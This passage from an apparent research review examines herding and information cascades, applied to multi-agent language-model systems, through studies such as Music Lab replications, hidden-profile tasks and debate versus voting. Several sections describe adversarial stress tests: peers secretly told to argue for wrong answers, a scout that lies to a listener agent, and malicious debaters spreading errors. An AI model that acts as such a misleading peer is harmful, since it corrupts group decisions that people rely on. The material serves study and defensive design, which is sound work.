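Shared errors also make agreement between agents less reliable. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, points out that as AI enters decision-making, more people act on the same signal, which makes a run of identical choices more likely. Suppose that the first two agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, and that they share one judgement on 30 per cent of cases and judge independently on the rest. They are both right 55.3 per cent of the time and both wrong 15.3 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are wrong in 21.7 per cent of cases, compared with 15.5 per cent if they judged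 every case independently.

### What can break a cascade

A long cascade contains no more evidence than a short one, so it should be easy to overturn. Suppose someone publishes the result of another test, as accurate as the private ones, and it favours B. An agent whose own test also favours B now has two results on each side and chooses B. One published result can therefore break a cascade of thousands of agents. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for tests that are right 75 per cent of the time. The probability that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 0.81 without any published results, 0.86 with an average of one per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

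This works only if agents understand that most of the earlier choices were copies. An agent that mistook 1,000 choices for 1,000 separate tests would dismiss the published result as an outlier.

The order in which agents choose also affects how reliable the group is. If everyone knows that the first agent has the most accurate information, all the others follow it, and the group is exactly as reliable as that agent. A better-informed agent that chooses later can break a wrong cascade, because it has reason to trust its own evidence over the crowd's. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least accurate to choose first. In a population that mixes strong and weak models, the strongest would then choose last, rather than write a first draft for the others to comment on.

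What agents can see also matters. If they saw one another's test results as well as the choices, contrary results would accumulate and eventually outweigh a bad start. Honeybee scouts come close to this, because each recruit's dance conveys her own assessment of the site. A choice between adopting and rejecting conveys much less. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee (1991) that people's behaviour generally converges on the right action if they can choose from a continuous range of actions. Wrong herds still occur in Banerjee's model, which has such a range, but they depend on an unusual assumption about the payoffs.

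### Why people's mistakes tend to fade

People follow one another less than the model predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) credits Anderson and Holt with first documenting cascades experimentally, in 1997. A later review of such experiments found that people rely on their own information more often than is good for their results. This makes individuals somewhat less accurate but helps the group, because choices that go against the crowd reveal evidence that a cascade would have hidden.

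Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, turned this observation into a measure. For any option, it plots the probability that the next person chooses it against the share of earlier people who did. A wrong majority can last only if it reaches a share at which this probability is at least as large as the share itself. Otherwise new people choose the wrong option at a lower rate than earlier people did, and the majority shrinks.

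Van de Rijt applied the test to an experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2007), in which 20 or 40 people in turn drew a ball from a hidden urn and guessed which of two urns it was. When about 90 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 per cent of the next guesses were also wrong, and when about 64 per cent were wrong, the figure was 57 per cent. Earlier guesses clearly influenced people, but too weakly to sustain the error. Van de Rijt also tested seven pairs of options, such as pictures or song fragments. Each time, he gave the less-liked option a false lead and had people choose until each option's share of the choices settled. The option that people preferred on their own always overtook the other.

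This doesn't guarantee that groups correct themselves. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) found that a narrow majority can itself strongly influence choices, and that a worse option can stay ahead if this influence outweighs the difference in quality. Suppose that people pick the worse option 40 per cent of the time when neither option leads. A narrow majority for the worse option will sustain itself if it raises that figure to 55 per cent, but will disappear if it raises it only to 45 per cent.

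Researchers can measure the same curve for AI agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tests of a single agent can predict a whole cascade if the tests show the agent what it would see in the group.

### Music Lab

A real market runs only once, so nobody can tell whether its hits would succeed a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several markets side by side. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Most participants came from a website popular with teenagers.

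A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero. Because these replicate worlds were separate runs of the same population on the same task, any lasting difference between them beyond sampling noise had to come from the influence of early choices.

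The researchers did this twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the visitors who saw no counts. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The ranking probably explains much of the increase, but the layout also changed, and the share of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent.

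Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose alone, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Salganik and colleagues therefore said the process resembled an information cascade but was not identical to one. Visitors still listened to the songs, and what they heard continued to affect their choices.

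That may be why the worlds improved with time. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking by visitors who saw no download counts. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. He suggests that the first visitors had to pick a few songs blindly from 48 and missed many good ones, whereas later visitors used the counts to find songs worth hearing. In a follow-up experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts partway through, making the most popular song appear the least popular. According to van de Rijt's reanalysis, the better song regained ground in all 20 pairs where the reversal had favoured the worse one, although the experiment ended before the recovery was complete.

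### The same experiment with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues designed their song experiment to replicate Music Lab. They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. Each agent received a short persona giving its age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Its recommendations were added to the counts that the next agent saw.

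For each of 13 models, the study ran one independent world of 1,440 agents without counts and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 overall. In eight of the influence worlds, the titles appeared in random order with their counts (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended titles came first (strong influence).

They used three main measures. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far an influence world has moved from the independent baseline. If song *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the recommendations in the influence world and *q*ᵢ in the independent one, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

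*p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero when each song's share of recommendations is the same with and without influence. If two songs each receive half the recommendations from independent agents and influence changes this to 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with no independent recommendations would otherwise make the divergence infinite.

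Unpredictability, the second measure, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, across all songs and all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. It averaged 0.0292 under strong influence for the eight models that do not reason at length before answering. With 48 songs, this means that about 70 per cent of one world's recommendations would have to go to different songs to match another's (0.0292 × 48/2). When agents of the same models chose alone, the figure was about 7 per cent.

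The third measure, van de Rijt's test of self-correction, is the change in the correlation with the independent ranking from the first half of a run to the second.

On average, the agents diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that don't reason diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Among individual models, GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

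The researchers also compared the first 30 agents in each world with all the later ones. The table shows how strongly the songs' eventual shares correlated with independent choices and with the choices of the first 30 agents.

| Population | Independent choices, weak influence | Independent choices, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
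| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely determined the final ranking and the model's independent preferences hardly mattered, which is close to a cascade in the strict sense. With GPT-5, early choices also predicted the final ranking well, but so did the model's independent choices. Its early agents were probably just a representative sample of the model's preferences. A high correlation between early choices and the final ranking is therefore a warning sign only when independent choices correlate weakly with that ranking.

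The human figures for the first 30 visitors are less certain. Visitors to Music Lab downloaded only one or two songs each, so 30 of them made about 40 downloads, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. A smaller sample is noisier, which lowers the correlation however strongly the visitors follow one another.

People's choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The agents' choices moved closer to it in some worlds and further away in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

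Making the non-reasoning models' outputs less random did not reduce their divergence, which rose slightly on average. Having agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four lowered divergence for every model and cut the average from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of this drop is automatic, because an agent that has to pick 12 titles can't pick only the top four. Even so, the result suggests that agents follow one another less when they have to inspect more options.

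### How much the song experiment proves

Hashemi and colleagues describe their human figures as a benchmark, not a controlled comparison. Nobody has yet run the same task with people. Visitors to Music Lab heard real recordings and could try as many songs as they liked, while agents read lyrics and had to assess exactly four. Agents first chose from titles alone, which give little information about a song, so the counts may have been the best evidence they had. People tended to pick songs near the top of the list even when the order was random. Some of their apparent following under strong influence may therefore have been a habit of starting at the top, in which case the difference between people and agents is larger than it appears.

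Every population also consisted of copies of one model that differed only in their personas. Agents running on different models might follow one another less, or they might follow whichever model went first.

The most important limitation is that no song was the right answer. An agent that recommends songs to other people may reasonably take earlier recommendations as evidence of what people like, so divergence from the baseline isn't necessarily a mistake. Unpredictability is harder to justify, because if one option is best and eight runs of one population end with eight different favourites, at least seven of the runs are wrong. The same would apply to agents choosing a software library by how many other agents already use it.

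### Following on questions with a right answer

Results are more mixed in experiments where decisions have right answers, and some find that agents follow too little. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four language models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier study. The models traded on their private information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades accounted for at most 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. When the models did cascade, they traded against the trend instead of with it. They relied on their own information even when following would have paid better, and remained reluctant to follow after the researchers explained how to maximise profit. *Steering the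 Herd* (2025) similarly found that language models need stronger public evidence than an ideal reasoner before they enter a cascade. They overreact to private signals that contradict what they already believe.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) helps explain why some studies find too much following and others too little. Nine models each received a private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with a stated accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight an ideal reasoner would give. When clues and advisers were right 70 per cent of the time, the models underweighted both, giving 0.85 to their own clue and 0.71 to each adviser. When the accuracy was only 55 per cent, they still underweighted their own clue, at 0.81, but overweighted each adviser, at about 1.55. It made no difference whether the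 advisers were people or AI systems.

With these weights, the second agent in the cascade model would tend to follow the first at 55 per cent accuracy, even against its own clue, so a single choice could start a cascade. The cascade would then be wrong 45 per cent of the time, as often as one agent alone. In the trials at that accuracy where a clue and an opinion cancelled out, the models sided with the adviser 60 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent accuracy they did so 39 per cent of the time, which is closer to tossing a coin than to always trusting their own clue. The coin-toss version's error rate of 24.7 per cent may therefore describe them better than the 15.5 per cent for agents that always trust their own clue.

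The effect of accuracy is less certain than it looks from these numbers, because the tasks also differed in subject. The 55 per cent task was about law and the 70 per cent task was about investment, and models may defer more to lawyers. The opinions were also scripted, so no agent's choice could influence the next agent.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes a broader objection to experiments with scripted opinions. When a prompt states how many others chose each answer, leading models recognise a classic psychology experiment and may behave as it seems to require. When the researchers replaced the stated counts in one such study with a round-table discussion, the herding shrank considerably or disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues used counts of real choices by earlier agents, which answers part of the objection, but their prompts still displayed the numbers. This hardly matters for many practical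 purposes, because agents that browse code repositories or shops see download counts and star ratings all the time, and a designer needs to know how they react to them, whatever the reason.

It is also unclear whether more capable models follow less. Among Hashemi and colleagues' 13 models, those with higher scores on a general ability index diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the reverse. Small models agreed with one another about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to later agents locking in on the first agent's decision. But large models might also agree because each would have made the same decision alone,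 and agreement rates cannot separate the two explanations without a baseline of decisions made independently.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from groups that answered both alone and after contact. In *POIROT* (2026), the agents of a failed multi-agent system voted on which component had caused the failure, and the researchers knew the answer. Some committees voted independently, while in others each agent first read how the other agents had assessed their own work. Reading these assessments made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and test. Unanimity ranged from 0 to 39 per cent of cases when agents voted independently, and from 30 to 79 per cent when they read the assessments first. The worst result came from a simulated trading firm running on a DeepSeek model, where unanimity rose from 0 to 55 per cent while the share of individual votes that were exactly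 right fell from 35 to 9 per cent. One agent reported no anomalies when voting alone, but after reading the assessments it accused an innocent component as well as the guilty one.

Longer discussion does not restore the lost independence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three agents that debated with three that each reconsidered their answers alone. Debate consistently made all three agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. After twelve rounds, the debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for those that had worked alone. Some debates improved accuracy, so a group can become more accurate while its agreement becomes weaker evidence that its answer is right.

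Peers are sometimes right, so telling agents to resist them can also prevent useful corrections. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in which most methods that protected a model from wrong peers also made it less willing to accept correction from right ones. Reasoning improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of correction on questions a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on harder questions and questions of fact. A measurement of following should therefore count how many right answers become wrong after contact with peers and how many wrong answers become right.

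Even a favourable balance between the two does not ensure a better group decision. In another *POIROT* test, with GPT-OSS 120B, reading the others' assessments raised the share of individual votes that were exactly right from 20 to 36 per cent. But the committee's decisions became no more accurate, because unanimous votes tripled, leaving fewer independent opinions to combine.

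## Sharing leads while keeping judgements independent

Agents that never see one another's choices avoid copying mistakes, but they also can't share discoveries. If only one of twenty agents finds an excellent software library, the other nineteen will vote without having heard of it. Honeybee scouts avoid this problem by following dances to a site and then judging the site for themselves. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008) built a model in which they could separately vary how much bees follow dances and how independently they judge sites.

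### A model with two kinds of influence

The model has 200 scouts and five nest sites, with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Time passes in steps. At each step a scout is either dancing for one of the sites or idle, and at the start all of them are idle. An idle scout finds site *j* and begins to dance for it with probability

*p*ⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λ*f*ⱼ

Here πⱼ is the chance that she would find the site without help, which is 5 per cent for each site, and *f*ⱼ is the share of all scouts that are dancing for it. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the dances influence where she goes. At λ = 0 she ignores them, and at λ = 1 she finds sites only by following them.

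Suppose 20 per cent of the scouts are dancing for one site and 10 per cent for another. At λ = 0.8, an idle scout takes up the first site with probability 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 17 per cent, and the second with probability 9 per cent. At λ = 0.2, the probabilities are 8 and 6 per cent, so the first site gains much less from its lead.

A second parameter, μ (mu), is the chance that a scout dances without judging the site herself. If she judges it, the length of her dance equals the site's quality multiplied by a random error. If she doesn't, the length varies around the same value for every site.

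The size of the error depends on σ (sigma). For accurate scouts, with σ at 0.2, typical estimates range from 8.2 to 12.2 for the best site and from 7.4 to 11.0 for the second-best. These ranges overlap so much that a dance for the best site would outlast a dance for the second-best only about 65 per cent of the time. For noisy scouts, with σ at 1, the figure is 53 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

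List and colleagues ran the model 250 times for each setting, with 300 steps per run and μ at zero. By their stronger criterion, a site won if it finished with more than twice as many dancers as any other site and more than 20 per cent of all scouts were dancing.

| Weight on dances (λ) | Accurate scouts: best site wins | Accurate scouts: no decision | Noisy scouts: best site wins | Noisy scouts: no decision |
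|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | 37.6% | 62.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 95.2% | 2.8% | 97.2% |

The swarm almost never chose a wrong site, but it failed to decide when scouts mostly ignored dances. Scouts that judged sites noisily but followed dances closely did far better than accurate scouts that mostly ignored dances.

A short calculation explains the pattern. Once the dancing has settled down, the share of scouts dancing for a site equals the share that takes it up at each step multiplied by the number of steps a dance lasts. If *f*₀ is the share of idle scouts and *q*ⱼ the quality of the site, then *f*ⱼ = *f*₀*q*ⱼ*p*ⱼ. Putting in the formula for *p*ⱼ and solving for *f*ⱼ gives

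*f*ⱼ = *f*₀*q*ⱼ(1 − λ)πⱼ / (1 − λ*f*₀*q*ⱼ)

At λ = 0 the support for each site is proportional to its quality, so the best site has only ten dancers for every nine at the second-best. As λ rises, the denominator shrinks most for the best site. That site has roughly 1.25 times as many dancers as the second-best at λ = 0.2, twice as many at 0.5 and seven times as many at 0.8. The criterion is a factor of two, so whether a run meets it at λ = 0.5 depends on chance.

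Under a weaker criterion, where the site with the most dancers wins, accurate scouts picked the best site in 70.4 per cent of runs even at λ = 0.2. Much of the trouble at low λ therefore comes from requiring a clear margin. Bees may need one, since no bee counts all the dances. A computer can count agents' verdicts exactly, so AI agents depend less on support building on itself to reach a decision. They still need to share leads, because otherwise too few of them will examine a good option that is hard to find.

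Scouts can also rely too much on following others. At λ = 1 they never find a site, because no scout is dancing at the start and none searches alone, so some independent search has to continue.

Copying becomes dangerous as μ rises. List and colleagues show a run with accurate scouts, λ at 0.8 and μ at 1, in which scouts still followed dances but none judged the sites for themselves. After a little scattered dancing, the swarm quickly converged on the second-worst site. Any other site could have won, because dances were equally long for all of them. This resembles the cascades of the previous section, except that chance alone picks the winner. A swarm can tolerate some copying, though. In runs with intermediate values of μ, the best site still won consistently as long as enough scouts judged for themselves.

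The values of λ and μ are assumptions, not measurements from real swarms. The model also assumes that scouts' errors are unrelated. Judging separately keeps members of a group from copying each other's mistakes, but it does not help if they all make the same mistake on their own. For example, if every scout overrated the second-best site by 20 per cent, its apparent quality would be 10.8 and the swarm would reliably choose it.

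### A rule for agents, and one way to apply it

The model suggests that AI agents should be free to tell one another what to examine, but that each should record its own verdict from the evidence before seeing any other agent's. This corresponds to a high λ and a μ of zero in the model.

*The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes a version of this called sealed answers. An agent that is sent another's conclusion must record its own in a permanent log before it can open the message. The idea goes back to the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds, with the first round done independently. The paper also claims that the errors of two such investigations are uncorrelated, which is too optimistic if both agents run on the same model or read the same documents.

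Asking agents to ignore one another's messages for a while protects their independence less than withholding the messages. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) prompts debating agents to work out the key steps again before they read their peers' answers. But the same prompt already contains those answers, so they can still influence the agents' work.

Suppose six agents have to choose a library that reads spreadsheets for an accounting program. Each agent first searches alone and submits the names of promising libraries, with links but no ratings. A coordinating program removes the duplicates, which leaves four candidates, A to D. Only one agent found D. The program then assigns each candidate to three agents, so each agent inspects two. Each agent installs its two libraries, runs them on the same 50 sample files, and records its scores and the test results behind them in a log that the other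 agents cannot read.

A and D have the best scores. The coordinator sends both to the agents that have not yet examined them, without revealing why. It also assigns a few weaker candidates, so that agents can't guess that a library they receive late is popular. The better libraries now get more attention, as better sites do in a swarm, but no agent has seen another's score. When each agent records its preference, four choose A and two choose D.

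Next the coordinator publishes the test results but still withholds the agents' preferences. One agent has noticed that A rounds amounts above ten million. The others repeat that test and see the same fault. They then record a second verdict and name the result that changed their minds. All six now choose D. If the verdicts had shifted without anyone naming a result, the coordinator would have kept the first count.

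This procedure takes more work than a single vote, since agents inspect the leading candidates twice as often and record two verdicts. It makes sense for a choice that is hard to reverse. For small choices, one agent and a test may be enough.

There is some evidence that AI agents benefit from sharing leads. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and real. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 while processing 6.5 million. The comparison is loose because about half of the group's finds were outside the core code assigned to the lone agents. Within the core code, the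 two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a designer who wants to find as many as possible would want to use both.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Separate voting fails when no agent has enough information to answer correctly. Stasser and Titus introduced a task of this kind, which psychologists call a hidden profile, in 1985 to study groups of people. The facts that all members share favour the wrong option, and facts held by single members favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a later review of many such experiments, in which groups talked much more about shared facts than about unique ones. These groups also found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

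Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) assembled 65 hidden profiles for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of them, four agents must decide whether to evacuate people through a tunnel to a town, over a bridge to a city, or up a hill. All four know that the town and the city are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire has blocked the truck. None of these four facts is conclusive alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, which is still accessible by road.

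On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8 per cent of the time before discussion, so no method of counting their votes could have corrected the error. Discussion raised this to 23.3 per cent, but agents that had all the facts from the start reached 73.3 per cent. Groups of people improved from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. Across all tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 per cent and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent.

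More discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds than after 15. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Telling the agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy to 46.7 per cent. Having one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

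The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. When Li and colleagues made each agent's first message include everything it knew, scores on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 per cent in ordinary discussion to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 groups, and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. A less demanding procedure achieved much of the same gain. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. GPT-4.1 groups scored 80.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 72.7 per cent.

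These tasks show how badly a group can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often groups will fail. Li and colleagues generated most of them with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. Each agent also had little private information, whereas an agent that has read a thousand log files cannot post them all and has to guess which details the others lack.

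Anthropic's experiments suggest that newer models have only partly overcome the problem. Groups of four agents chose between two options in tasks such as hiring or buying property, with 400 trials per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 picked the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although one agent with all the facts was right in nearly every trial. These weaker groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a single coin for the whole group, because the facts they shared favoured the wrong option.

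Sharing every fact may still not lead to a good decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of people shared more with a language model as facilitator but made no better decisions. Other research it cites found that a fact carries more weight when more members hold it, and the paper reports a similar effect in a language model that saw labels stating who held each fact. A coordinator should therefore list each fact once and record where it came from. It can then count three agents' readings of the same log file as one observation, and the results of three separate tests as three.

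### Deciding whom to believe

An agent that readily accepts unfamiliar facts from one peer is easy to deceive. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. When Anthropic raised that rate, the share of correct routing decisions stayed near 85 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62 per cent for the weaker Sonnet models.

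Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models did better than older ones, but the second policy was designed for the possibility that a scout might be lying, and none of the models had that information in advance.

According to Anthropic, no single level of trust can fix both problems. Scepticism protects a group from the liar, but it also makes the group dismiss the one member that has the deciding fact. The listener could catch the liar because other scouts had seen some of the same things, but in a hidden profile no other member has seen the deciding fact. Believing only what two sources confirm would therefore stop the liar but guarantee failure on the hidden profile.

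Bees treat a lone report as a reason to go and look. In the same way, when one agent says the dam is about to release water, another should check the dam. The second agent can then judge the evidence rather than the source. This fails when nobody else can check, for instance because the fact comes from a private conversation. The group then has to go by how reliable the source has been, and Anthropic points out that AI agents mostly have no reputations or courts to help them with this.

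### What happens when agents see verdicts too early

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a common arrangement that breaks the rule. One agent made the final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five peers, without first giving an answer of its own. The researchers secretly told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

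A single misleading peer also did more damage when it wrote more. Lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered one model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on some questions. Peers running on stronger models were also more persuasive. Most of the models in the study are now old, but a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable. Siding with three peers out of five is sensible if they are honest and reached their judgements separately, but the deciding agent cannot tell whether either is true, and its own knowledge no longer affects the decision.

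Answering first does not solve this if the agent can then freely change its answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer alone, read the bare answers of six scripted peers and then answer again. When three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers. When all six agreed on one wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9 per cent. When all six agreed on the right answer, the models corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers, up from 32.7 per cent. This effect was smaller, probably in part because the questions a model first got wrong were harder.

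Peers who gave wrong answers also made existing mistakes more alike. When all the peers backed the same wrong answer, 56.8 per cent of initially wrong answers changed to match it, compared with about 20 per cent when the peers did not all back it. A population can therefore lose its independence even where its accuracy cannot fall any further. Sealing each agent's first verdict prevents this only if the group keeps and counts those verdicts.

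Real peers do less harm than six scripted ones that are all wrong. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents saw one another's actual answers. When at least one peer was right, 33.1 per cent of wrong answers changed to the right one, whereas 24.4 per cent of right answers changed to a peer's wrong one. Both figures allow for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, and exclude agents that changed their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any peers. On questions where the five disagreed, agents asked to reconsider in this way changed their answers 37 per cent of the time, so a test of conformity that lacks this comparison will attribute to peers many changes that happen without them.

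Whether contact helps or harms depends largely on how many members are right at the start. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested group discussions on questions that invite common misconceptions. Groups that started mostly right reached the right answer 71 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while groups that started mostly wrong did so 0 to 32 per cent of the time. Raising the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference.

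Hu explains why it is hard to undo only the harmful changes after agents revise their answers. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so recognising harmful changes requires recognising which first answers were right. Hu measured how well models' stated confidence and internal activity separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, and Hu estimates that a group would need about 0.96 to avoid settling on wrong answers. Outside evidence, such as a test result or a retrieved document, does not have this limit.

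Telling agents to stand firm makes them more likely to resist wrong peers but less likely to accept right ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured this trade-off in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. On a test of general knowledge, the strongest earlier method, a prompt that asks the model to reflect, preserved an extra 7.9 per cent of correct answers against wrong peers but made models reject an extra 15.3 per cent of valid corrections. The researchers' own prompt, which told models to change their answers only for a reason they could name, did no better.

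Step-by-step reasoning was the exception, raising resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6 on subjects such as mathematics. Hussain and Nielbo therefore advise having agents derive an answer before they see their peers' answers. In their experiment, the peers' answers were already in the prompt while the models reasoned, so withholding them until the agents have derived their own might work better than these figures suggest.

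Their results also bear on appointing a devil's advocate. One peer that gave the right answer among several wrong ones reduced following by 7.5 points, but a peer that disagreed with the majority and was also wrong made no clear difference. Dissent helped when it introduced the right answer, which an agent told simply to object may not do.

### Debate compared with voting

The usual alternative to separate votes is a debate, in which agents answer, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two on seven sets of questions, with five agents running on the same small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote on the first answers averaged 76.9 per cent, against 73.8 for the best form of debate and 72.1 for a single agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0 per cent. The largest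 loss from debate was in arithmetic, where Qwen agents scored 99 per cent by voting and 67 per cent after five rounds of reading all the others' answers. Debate did better on some sets, such as medical questions with Qwen, but only by a few points.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect no gain. Suppose that an agent's belief is an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and that it answers by drawing a ball. It is right 60 per cent of the time. It now hears an answer from a peer with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.6 the share of right balls rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 3/6. The expected share is

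0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Individual debates drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average the agents only become more alike.

The proof assumes that agents add up answers and ignore the reasons for them. A defender of debate would reject this assumption, because they expect an agent to change its mind when a peer points out a flaw, which cannot happen in the urn model. In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues let agents revise their answers only until they were right and then froze them, which required knowing the right answers. Debate then reached 82.9 per cent after five rounds, well above the vote. Discussion can therefore produce good answers, but the agents fail to keep them.

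Hao and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two methods on 4,900 questions. A vote on the agents' first answers scored 76.2 per cent. The score rose to 77.35 per cent both after a round of debate with full reasoning and after each agent reconsidered alone, but the debate used 57 per cent more tokens. Debate and reconsidering alone each got 107 questions right that the other got wrong.

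The best argument for separate voting is that it matched or beat debate on most of these tests with less computation, while keeping the votes independent enough for the tally to be informative. It also limits the harm a hostile member can do. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) observes that the channel through which an honest peer corrects a mistake also lets a malicious one spread it. In a separate vote, a hostile agent can cast its own vote but can't influence how the others vote.

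The case for discussion is strongest when one member knows or notices something that the others can check. Four agents that each hold a quarter of the evacuation facts will vote for the wrong place, however carefully each one thinks. A coding agent with a failing test should outweigh any number of agents that merely like the library, but a vote on first impressions doesn't give it that weight.

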